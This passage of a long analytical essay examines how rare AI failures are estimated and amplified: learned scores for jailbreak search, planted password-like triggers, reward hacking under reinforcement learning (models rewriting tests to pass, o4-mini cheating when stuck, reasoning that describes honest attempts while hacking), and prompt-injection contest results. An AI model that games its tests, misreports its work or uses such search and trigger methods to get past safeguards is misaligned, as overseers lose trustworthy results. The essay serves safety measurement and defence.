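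Selecting only for length also favoured prompts that got past the provider's safety filter. The filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only about 30% of those in the fourth set.

### What makes a score useful

Length is unusually easy to score. If the failure is a harmful answer, there is no obvious way to measure from a polite refusal how close the model came to giving one. Wang and colleagues regard the score as the bottleneck of subset simulation, because designing a good score normally requires knowing what the failure set looks like.

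Their solution is to learn the score from examples. They took conversations labelled as safe or as successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and ran them through Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that judges whether a conversation is safe. They scored each new conversation by comparing that model's internal activity on it with its activity on the two labelled groups. With at least one attacker per 1,000 users, their estimates of the jailbreak rate were off by 2.6% on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The kind of score that had worked best for misread handwritten digits did worse on jailbreaks. The method needs examples of failures to start with, so it is better suited to finding more failures of a known kind than to finding the first.

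Repeated sampling gives a more general score. As Jones and colleagues point out, a single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, but the probability of the behaviour is continuous. Suppose an attacker sends two prompts 1,000 times each and gets three bad answers from one and none from the other. The first prompt is probably the better starting point, even though the model refused it 997 times. This method takes many queries, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the model works.

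Even a mediocre score greatly reduces the number of trials needed. An ideal score makes failures ten times more common in each new set. If a mediocre one only triples their share each time, the share rises from one in a million to above one in ten after 11 rounds, or about 10,900 trials. That is roughly twice as many trials as with an ideal score, but still about a hundredth as many as with blind sampling.

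A mediocre score makes the estimate much less accurate. If the best-scoring tenth of a set contains only three-tenths of its failures, each round discards the other seven-tenths, and the calculated rate is far too low. Separate clusters of failures cause a similar problem even when the score is accurate. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the samples can get trapped in one region of the input space and give an inaccurate estimate. This matters to a developer who wants to know the size of the failure set, whereas an attacker needs to find only one cluster.

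Even with a good score, a search needs a way to make new inputs near the best ones. This is difficult in text because changing one word can change the meaning completely. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often small language models of one, two and four layers would choose a particular token next. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, earlier methods that search through input text often found no triggering input and wrongly estimated the rate as zero.

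Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. These numbers vary continuously, so the search can take a small step in any direction. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best existing one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. But the search needs full access to the model, and it produces internal numbers rather than text that anybody could type.

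### Learning from weaker versions

Researchers tried guided search on agents trained by trial and error before language models were widely used. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses failures that unguided testing would miss. Its example is a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, confirming this directly with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles of driving without an accident.

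They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated human body standing from random starting poses and failed if it fell. They recorded each run only as a failure or a success, and argued that subset simulation would work badly here because every run before the first failure would score the same.

Uesato and colleagues got their score from the agents' own training records, which contain many failures because agents fail often early in training. They trained a neural network on these records to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. To test the finished agent, they drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the results, and the search figures are medians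 over five agents of each kind.

| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, blind | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, blind | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, guided, including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, blind | 11,000 | 510,000 |
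| Runs to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs to find a failure in driving and 3,100 times fewer in standing. The gain was much smaller for estimating the failure rate (14 times for driving and 34 times for standing), because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The searchers could only choose among starting conditions from the same distribution as in the blind test, so they couldn't invent a bizarre track or an impossible pose. Selection among these ordinary situations was enough to raise the failure rate from one in 110,000 to about one in 33.

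Blind testing could easily have missed these failures. Training the standing agent took just under 300,000 runs, and a blind test would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing the finished agent fall once. In another test, the researchers compared 50 versions of the standing agent saved during training. Blind testing found no failures in 36 of them, so the researchers couldn't use it to rank those versions. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable.

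The method relies on weaker versions of an agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures, so it would not help find a failure unrelated to those earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the standing agents, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, and for one of them it found none, because an agent can learn to handle the exact cases it failed on and still fail on others. The predictor did better because it could generalise from old failures to similar situations.

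Angell and colleagues estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers by sampling from a deliberately weakened version of it. They add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity that makes it more likely to answer harmful requests. They then count each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If the original is 1,000 times less likely to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure rates of around one in 10,000.

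This search covers possible answers to a fixed request, while Uesato and colleagues searched over situations. It also requires access to the model's internals, so developers and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it, but someone who can only send prompts cannot.

### How far away the nearest failure is

For images, researchers can measure how close an ordinary input is to a failure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a picture that a classifier labels correctly and makes noisy copies by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose the classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

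Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. In any single direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is a distance d away, the chance of crossing it is therefore

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If one noisy copy in a million goes wrong, μ is 0.000001 and d is about 4.75σ. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the typical length of the noise is σ × √150,528, or about 388σ. There is therefore an error about 82 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

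Random noise makes a large total change to the input but spreads it over 150,528 directions, and only about σ of it points towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into the direction that leads to the boundary. Rarity gives little protection against this, because if noise causes an error one time in a billion, the nearest error is 6σ away, only 26% further than if it causes one in a million.

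Real classifiers don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several neural networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The largest deviation came from a network trained to resist this kind of search, whose errors were somewhat further away than predicted.

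In one example, noise made a network misclassify a panda as a miniature poodle about once in 1,000 tries. The formula predicted that the nearest image misclassified as a poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. When the researchers accepted any wrong label, they found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

A theorem also covers failure sets of any shape. If a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No shape puts the typical noisy copy further from an error than a flat boundary does. The theorem bounds the distance from noisy copies, so a particular clean image could be further away.

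A searcher near a failure still has to find which direction leads to it. Ford and colleagues used the classifier's gradient, which shows, for all 150,528 pixel values at once, how a small change to each would affect the result. Someone without the gradient has to work out the direction from the classifier's answers, which takes many more tries.

The distance formula doesn't carry over directly to language, because words can't change by a fraction. But Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who can measure these differences can use them to choose the next wording.

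### Triggers that work like passwords

Guided search fails when near misses score the same as other misses. For example, a customer-service model might see a random six-digit order number in every request and misbehave on only one of them. Its natural rate is again one in a million. If the trigger is 482913, order 482912 gets the same normal answer as order 482000. Every safe input has the same score, so the top-scoring tenth is an arbitrary tenth, and the chance of failure is still one in a million in the sixth set. After 5,500 trials, the searcher has about a 0.55% chance of having found the number, the same as with blind sampling.

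A person who already knows the number needs one try.

Blind sampling is not a practical way to find longer triggers either. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of 12 random lower-case letters, so a service that handled 50 million inputs a day, each a different guess, would need about five million years to try them all. Someone who trained the model could have planted such a string on purpose. Its natural rate would be practically zero, and neither ordinary use nor a large guided search would be likely to reveal it.

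Weaker versions of the model wouldn't necessarily help the search, because a copy saved before someone planted the trigger doesn't have the failure. Access to the model's internals might help, because the model has to recognise the trigger string somehow, and its internal activity could respond to part of the string even when its answer doesn't change.

A trigger that looks like a password blocks guided search only if partial matches leave the elicitation probability unchanged, and not every such trigger meets this condition. If getting the first half right raised the probability from zero to one in 1,000, an attacker could detect the change by sampling each guess a few thousand times, then search for the two halves separately. For the six-digit order number, that means at most 1,000 guesses for each half, though each guess at the first half would have to be repeated thousands of times. For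 a long string, the saving would be enormous.

Secrecy also stops offering protection once someone who has found or planted a trigger shares it. Everyone who receives a copy can then produce the failure on the first try, or within a few tries if the trigger doesn't always work.

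## Optimisers that select rare failures without aiming at them

A programmer who asks a model for 1,000 versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests can select a rare failure without looking for one. Suppose one version in a million rewrites the tests so that they always pass. That version gets a perfect score, so the programmer will tend to keep it whenever it turns up. The same rule would almost always discard an equally rare version that crashed.

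The covariance formula for prescribing covers both cases. Let w be how many times more likely the selection makes a given output. Then

failure rate after selection = μ × average w among the failures

Here μ is the chance that one ordinary output is a failure, because the programmer is choosing among outputs, not inputs. An optimiser, meaning any process that favours high scores, raises the failure rate when failures score well. The largest possible increase depends on how large w can get.

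### Best-of-n selection

The programmer's method is best-of-n: generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score. No rule can pick a failure from a batch that doesn't contain one, so the blind-sampling formula sets a limit:

chance of keeping a failure ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ ≤ n × μ

If μ is one in a million and n is 1,000, the limit is 0.1%. It holds for every selection rule, including one that always picks a failure when there is one.

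An increase of up to a thousandfold can still matter. A service that answers 50 million requests a day could go from about 50 failures a day to as many as 50,000. But the limit is proportional to μ, so a failure that is a thousand times rarer before selection is also a thousand times rarer in the worst case after selection.

### A ceiling for any optimiser

Training has no such obvious limit, because it changes the model instead of choosing from a fixed batch. Researchers often measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average of ln w over the optimised model's outputs. D is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed.

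D also limits the failure rate. Sort all outputs into failures and everything else, and call the failure rate after optimisation f. Ignoring the differences within each group can only lower the divergence, so

D ≥ f × ln(f/μ) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − f)/(1 − μ))

Expanding the logarithms gives

D ≥ f × ln(1/μ) + (1 − f) × ln(1/(1 − μ)) − h(f)

where h(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). The middle term is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. The last term, h(f), is never more than ln 2, the value it takes when f is one half. That leaves D ≥ f × ln(1/μ) − ln 2, or

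f ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/μ)

To compare this ceiling with the n × μ limit, we need D for best-of-n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that D is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If μ is one in a million, the ceiling is then (5.9 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 48%.

Best-of-1,000 can raise the failure rate to at most 0.1%, but another optimiser with the same D can raise it to 48%. For example, a training run could make failures 478,000 times more likely and everything else about half as likely. The resulting model would fail 48% of the time, and its D would also be 5.9, because the huge w on failures is averaged with a w below 1 on the rest. So two optimisers can move a model equally far, as measured by D, and differ almost 500-fold in how often the result fails.

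The gap widens as the failure gets rarer:

| Failure rate before optimisation | Limit for best-of-1,000 | Ceiling for any optimiser with D = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 72% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 24% |

The right-hand column is a worst case, not a forecast. An optimiser with a D of 5.9 might equally have removed the failure altogether. But the column shows that we can't conclude a failure is rare after training just from knowing D and knowing that it was very rare before.

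### Quantilizers

One way to keep w small is to build the limit into the optimiser. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by score, and draws at random from the top fraction q₀ instead of taking the best one.

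An option in the top tenth becomes ten times more likely, because the same total probability now covers a tenth of the options. The probability of any other option drops to zero. So w is at most 1/q₀, and no base risk can rise by more than that factor. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% can raise a one-in-a-million risk of failure to at most one in 10,000, even if every failure scores in the top 1%. The same limit applies to expected cost, since no harmful option becomes more than 100 times more likely.

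The main attraction of this limit is that it works without anyone knowing what the failures look like. But it applies to rare successes too. If only one program in 10,000 solves a hard problem, a top-1% quantilizer finds a solution at most 1% of the time. Someone who needs a solution reliably has to let w reach about 10,000, which also allows failures to become up to about 10,000 times as likely.

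The guarantee also depends on the ordinary options being safe. If 5% of them are harmful, a tenfold limit allows the quantilizer to choose a harmful one up to 50% of the time. The guarantee weakens when the quantilizer acts repeatedly. If it draws from the top tenth at each of six steps, a particular sequence of six actions can become 10⁶ times more likely, so a one-in-a-million sequence can become routine. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

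*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. Carey compared an agent trained to maximise the flawed score, an agent that imitated recorded human play, and quantilizers that imitated only the best-scoring recordings. In all three tasks, the maximiser got high scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it.

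Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of recordings worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those tasks was a pinball game, which theory had suggested would suit quantilizers best because it was the only one of the three where their performance guarantee applied. They may have done worse partly because they had to learn from samples. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games.

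### Reinforcement learning as repeated selection

Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so every batch starts from the same μ. In reinforcement learning, each round of selection changes the model that produces the next batch. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If each update doubled the odds of a one-in-a-million failure, its probability would reach about 50% after 20 updates. A guided search over inputs compounds its gains in much the same way.

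A failure usually has to occur before training can reward it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes training runs of 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each, or 76,800 answers in total. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the failure, and nothing else changes that chance, a run this long has only a 7% chance of producing it even once. Producing it a few times may not be enough either. The runs used another language model as the only judge of each answer. In one run, just five of the 76,800 answers were of a kind that might exploit the judge, and exploitation never became common.

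In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed such failures through training in a setting where they could measure them exactly. The task is an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 3, 5 and 9 to make 24 (3 × 5 + 9). The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. Training rewarded it for passing the test and for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle, and counted a reward hack whenever the test passed but the answer was wrong.

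They first trained eight publicly available models with reinforcement learning alone. Six learned to solve more puzzles and didn't hack. The other two learned to hack, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually did so about 60% of the time by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers had filtered the examples in the usual way, by keeping those that passed the test, which included the hacks.

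After fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were still close to zero. Reinforcement learning raised the rates of several models within 100 steps. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time when it always chose its most likely next word and 85% of the time with ordinary sampling. It nearly always rewrote the test to report success. Some models also stopped solving puzzles they had previously solved correctly.

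However, Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. The experiment also doesn't measure amplification from a very low starting rate, because "close to zero" on a few thousand puzzles could mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. But it does show that a test before reinforcement learning could have found almost no hacking in a model that would soon hack nearly all the time.

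A more precise starting rate would be of limited help in predicting when a model will become a habitual hacker. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take much longer to reach that point than one with a lower rate. Changing the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate can also change the timing for the same initial model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the flaw in the reward. It tended to start later when the behaviour that exploited the flaw was less closely associated with doing the task properly, presumably because the model then came across that behaviour less often.

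Training can also make a rare behaviour rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models that choose between a key, which usually works, and a hammer, which is occasionally the right choice. When a model hardly ever tried the hammer, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. In one run, however, the probability of switching to the hammer under one rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had never tried the switch under that rule and had probably learned it from other rules. Two runs with identical settings could have opposite outcomes.

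EleutherAI, a research group, suggests checking whether a model's chance of hacking is many orders of magnitude smaller than one over the number of answers in a training run. If it is, the run is very unlikely to produce a model that hacks. The group tried to estimate this chance by starting the model's reasoning with text that leads towards a hack, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were roughly 300 to 100,000 times too low. One reason was that most of the early hacks didn't start with any thought of hacking. At one checkpoint, the reasoning in 35 of 56 hacks contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The early hacks looked like accidents, and a check for deliberate cheating would have missed most of them. These models were learning from examples of hacks rather than by reinforcement, so the pattern may differ in an ordinary run.

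### Penalties and better rewards

Developers have two standard defences. They can subtract a penalty proportional to D from the reward, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started, and they can fix the reward so that failures stop scoring well.

The ceiling can be used to test the first defence. Suppose a developer wants a limit on D alone to guarantee that a one-in-a-million failure stays below 1% after training. By the first inequality in the derivation, which is tighter than the final formula when f is small, D could be at most about 0.08 nats. Picking the better of two outputs can already produce a D of 0.19, so this guarantee would rule out almost any useful training.

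In practice, developers set the strength of the penalty, β, and let D settle where it will. The optimum has a known form, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses in its proofs: each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(score/β), and then everything is rescaled to add up to 1. Take a problem that the model can't solve, so that honest answers score 0 and a hack scores 1. The odds of a hack at the optimum are

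μ × e^(1/β)

When μ is one in a million, a β of 0.1 gives a hacking rate of 2%, and a β of 0.05 gives 99.8%. The rate passes 50% when β falls below 1/ln(1/μ), which is 0.072 here. For a failure a thousand times rarer, the threshold falls only to 0.048. A penalty can therefore suppress a rare failure, but a modest change in the penalty's strength can affect the hacking rate more than a thousandfold change in rarity.

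The calculation changes when the model can sometimes solve the problem. If 10% of its ordinary answers are honest successes, they also score 1, so training multiplies them by the same factor as the hacks, and they remain 100,000 times more common however weak the penalty is. A failure's advantage depends on how much better it scores than the model's best honest answer. This fits o4-mini's habit of cheating when it was stuck, but it doesn't explain the models in *Countdown-Code* that abandoned correct solutions. My guess is that those models generalised. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, while each honest solution works on only one, so a habit rewarded on the hard puzzles spreads to the easy ones.

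The UK AI Security Institute tested the penalty directly in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The researchers trained four models on programming problems whose tests had three known loopholes, with β set at 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to hack at most of these settings, and they tended to learn faster when the penalty was lower. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, so the hacks were probably not very rare at the start. The study is therefore a better test of the penalty than of rarity. In a few runs, the higher penalty also seemed to produce models that hacked while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt, though the researchers treat this finding as preliminary.

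A penalty on D has another weakness when scores have no upper limit. Suppose one output in a billion scores a billion, and training makes the model produce such outputs 0.1% of the time. The average score rises to a million, but D is only about 0.013. If the outputs are one in a trillion and score a trillion, the same 0.1% rate raises the average to a billion and D to only 0.020. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses this problem and points out that a bounded reward prevents it. But a bounded reward doesn't prevent hacking in general. The pass-or-fail test in *Countdown-Code* was bounded and was still hacked.

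Developers could penalise large values of w more heavily instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) does this with Rényi divergences, a family of measures related to D, and proves that they rule out unlimited score inflation under certain conditions. One member of the family limits A, the average of w itself over the optimised model's outputs, where D averages its logarithm. In that case

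f ≤ √(μ × A)

For best-of-1,000, A is about 500, which limits the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to at most 2.2%, compared with 48% when using D. As with quantilizers, a tighter limit on failures also makes it harder to learn a rare but excellent solution.

Fixing the reward addresses the cause, because training then makes the failure rarer instead of spreading it, but somebody has to notice the flaw first. Some evidence suggests that hacking is containable, or at least far from inevitable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems with exploitable tests, shows hacking rates falling over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. But newer models also solve more of the problems honestly, and the results can't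 rule out that the hacking has moved to harder tasks.

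## Users and attackers who look for failures

An optimiser reaches a rare failure only if the failure scores well, but people can search for one deliberately. Someone whose request a model refuses can reword it and try again. If one version works, they can post it for others to use. Retrying makes it more likely that somebody finds a context that triggers the failure. After that, copying matters more than retrying, because others can use the same context without searching for it.

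### Who is looking, and why

Many of the people who look for failures mean no harm. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) lists money, revenge, personal satisfaction and curiosity among an attacker's possible rewards for breaking into a computer system. People have much the same reasons for trying to break AI models. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest to get past AI models' safeguards; 504 people registered and 217 actively took part (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*).

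A few curious users can account for most of a model's failures. Suppose that one input in 1,000 comes from somebody testing the model's limits, and that these inputs are 10,000 times as likely as ordinary ones to fall in the failure set. Then

overall rate = μ × (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000) ≈ 11μ

About ten of every eleven failures now come from a thousandth of the inputs. A developer who measured the failure rate only on everyone else's inputs would get an accurate rate for those users but underestimate it for the whole service by a factor of 11.

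Prizes attract more determined people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The contest used 22 models from the leading developers. It met all the conditions for a guided search because each try took little effort, feedback came in real time and the contestants chose what to try next.

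They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model eventually broke its rules on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers targeted.

Contestants did best when they hid instructions in something the agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. These indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat window. So the person who chooses the dangerous context may not be a user of the model. An employee who asks an agent to summarise the morning's email is using it in an ordinary way, but a stranger may have written part of the input.

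### Success after many attempts

If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the blind-sampling formula would give an attacker a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. Measured success rates are close to the formula's predictions at first, but fall below them as the number of attempts grows.

The closest example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections in a Gray Swan test had a success rate of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 against the later Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards.

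Anthropic has since retired the test that Gray Swan built from its 2025 contest, because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on the new model) uses a newer Gray Swan test and counts up to 15 attempts. The last column of the table shows what the overall success rate would be if the attempts were independent and each was as likely to succeed as the first.

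| Model | First attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

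The last three rows come from the same test, so they can be compared with one another but not with the rows above. Anthropic ran that test on its own models without extra safeguards, and on other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Extra safeguards on Anthropic's side therefore don't explain the gap between Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's successor, Claude Opus 5.5, did about as well or better on every prompt-injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

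Another reason to treat the 2.0% with some caution is that the test uses 1,130 attacks that people had already written against other models, chosen because they worked on several of them. An attacker who adapts to Opus 5 could succeed more often, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Reusing proven attacks can also be very effective. Zou and colleagues picked 4,700 of the contest's successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attack produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks produced nearly all of them in most models. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance, would succeed at least once 89% of the time, so there is little sign that repeated attacks did worse than independent attempts would. But an attacker using this collection starts with other people's best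 attacks, and the contestants who had to find those attacks succeeded only about once in 29 tries.

### Weak targets and strong ones

Measured success falls behind the formula because some targets resist much better than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt works on target i. Then

success within n attempts = average over all targets of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Weak targets fail early, and further attempts on them add nothing to the total. Later attempts count only against targets that have not yet failed, most of which are strong. For any n above 1, unequal targets therefore give a lower figure than equal ones with the same average.

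Dividing the targets into two groups is enough to reproduce the results for Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100. The vulnerability of real targets presumably varies more smoothly, and a thousand attempts or a better attacker might well succeed against some of the 37%.

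Near-identical attempts would also produce a shortfall, since a model that resists one attack will probably resist a slight variation on it. The averages alone can't separate the two explanations, but Anthropic's more detailed results can in at least one case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking, operated a computer through a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all on the same task. If the tasks had been equally vulnerable, we would expect the attacker to have succeeded on about nine of them.

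The average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the 14 tasks well. On the weak task, about 7.5% of attempts worked, which would give an attacker an even chance of success within nine tries. On each of the other 13, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 1.5%. An attacker who can choose the task will choose the weak one, where the success rate is 14 times the average.

The average can exaggerate progress too. On a set of 40 coding tasks, again with 200 attempts at each, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of about twelve, from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Claude Opus 5. The number of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. The new model is clearly better by both measures, but the second matters more to an attacker who has 200 tries and needs only one success.

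Other results show the same unevenness, which a single failure rate for a model would hide. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding setting, even without safeguards, while more than a sixth of first attempts succeeded through the graphical interface. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness on a Gray Swan test was in graphical computer use. In the HackerOne contest, about 98% of active players solved the first challenge and about 34% solved the last.

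### Copying a trigger

A context that triggers AI misbehaviour is usually text, an image or a file, and anyone who has a copy can send it again. But a patient who reacts badly to a drug can't make a stranger react by describing what happened. Publishing the patient's genes wouldn't create more carriers, though it might help doctors find existing ones.

Suppose that a model has a natural rate of one in 100 million, that every triggering context produces the failure, and that the service handles a billion inputs a day. Ordinary use then gives

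1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 failures a day

Now somebody posts a trigger that works half the time, and one input in 100,000 is a copy of it:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/2 = 5,000 failures a day

The copies make up 0.001% of the traffic but cause 500 times as many failures as the rest. Twenty copies a day would double the original number of failures.

The second calculation doesn't depend on the natural rate. If the failure were a thousand times rarer, ordinary use would produce one every 100 days, but copies of the trigger would still produce 5,000 a day. Rarity does affect how long it takes before someone has a trigger to post. At ten failures a day, the first user hits one by accident after a couple of hours on average, while at one every 100 days, the first may take months to appear unless someone searches for it.

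Using a known trigger can also raise the risk of AI failure far more than selecting patients can raise the risk of a drug reaction. Giving carbamazepine only to carriers of the risk allele in Taiwan would raise the reaction rate at most 13-fold. Pasting in the posted trigger raises the chance of failure from one in 100 million to one in two, a 50-million-fold increase.

With prompt injection, an attacker can cause many failures without repeating the attack. Anthropic points out that a single malicious instruction on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker targeting particular users. Users create the exposures when their agents read the page. If 10,000 agents read it in a day and the instruction works on 2% of them, one post causes 200 failures.

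A trigger found on one model may work on others. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The attacks in their collection also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. One attack, with only small changes for each task, produced 58% of the target behaviours in Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, which come from different companies. It is therefore risky to treat failures in different models as independent.

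People can share failed attempts to break in as well as successful ones. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list without repeating any. Each wrong guess shortens the list, so she could sell what she has learned to someone else, who would then expect to get in with less work. When only a few passwords remain, this information is worth almost as much as the correct password.

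### How much patching helps

The developer also learns of a publicized trigger, and can patch the model or block the trigger faster than any drug company can respond to a bad reaction. A trigger that spreads widely enough to cause thousands of failures a day is hard to hide from the people who run the service.

How quickly the developer stops the copying matters a great deal. In the example, ordinary use produces 3,650 failures a year. If copying runs at its full rate for three days before the patch, it produces 15,000, more than four years' worth of ordinary failures. The developer would have to stop it within about 18 hours to keep the copied failures below one year's ordinary ones.

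Monitoring can shorten the delay. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation immediately after answering. Measured against a slower and more expensive classifier, it picks up 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. Thousands of copies of one trigger should be easier to spot than thousands of unrelated failures because they resemble one another, and a reviewer needs to understand only one of them to understand them all.

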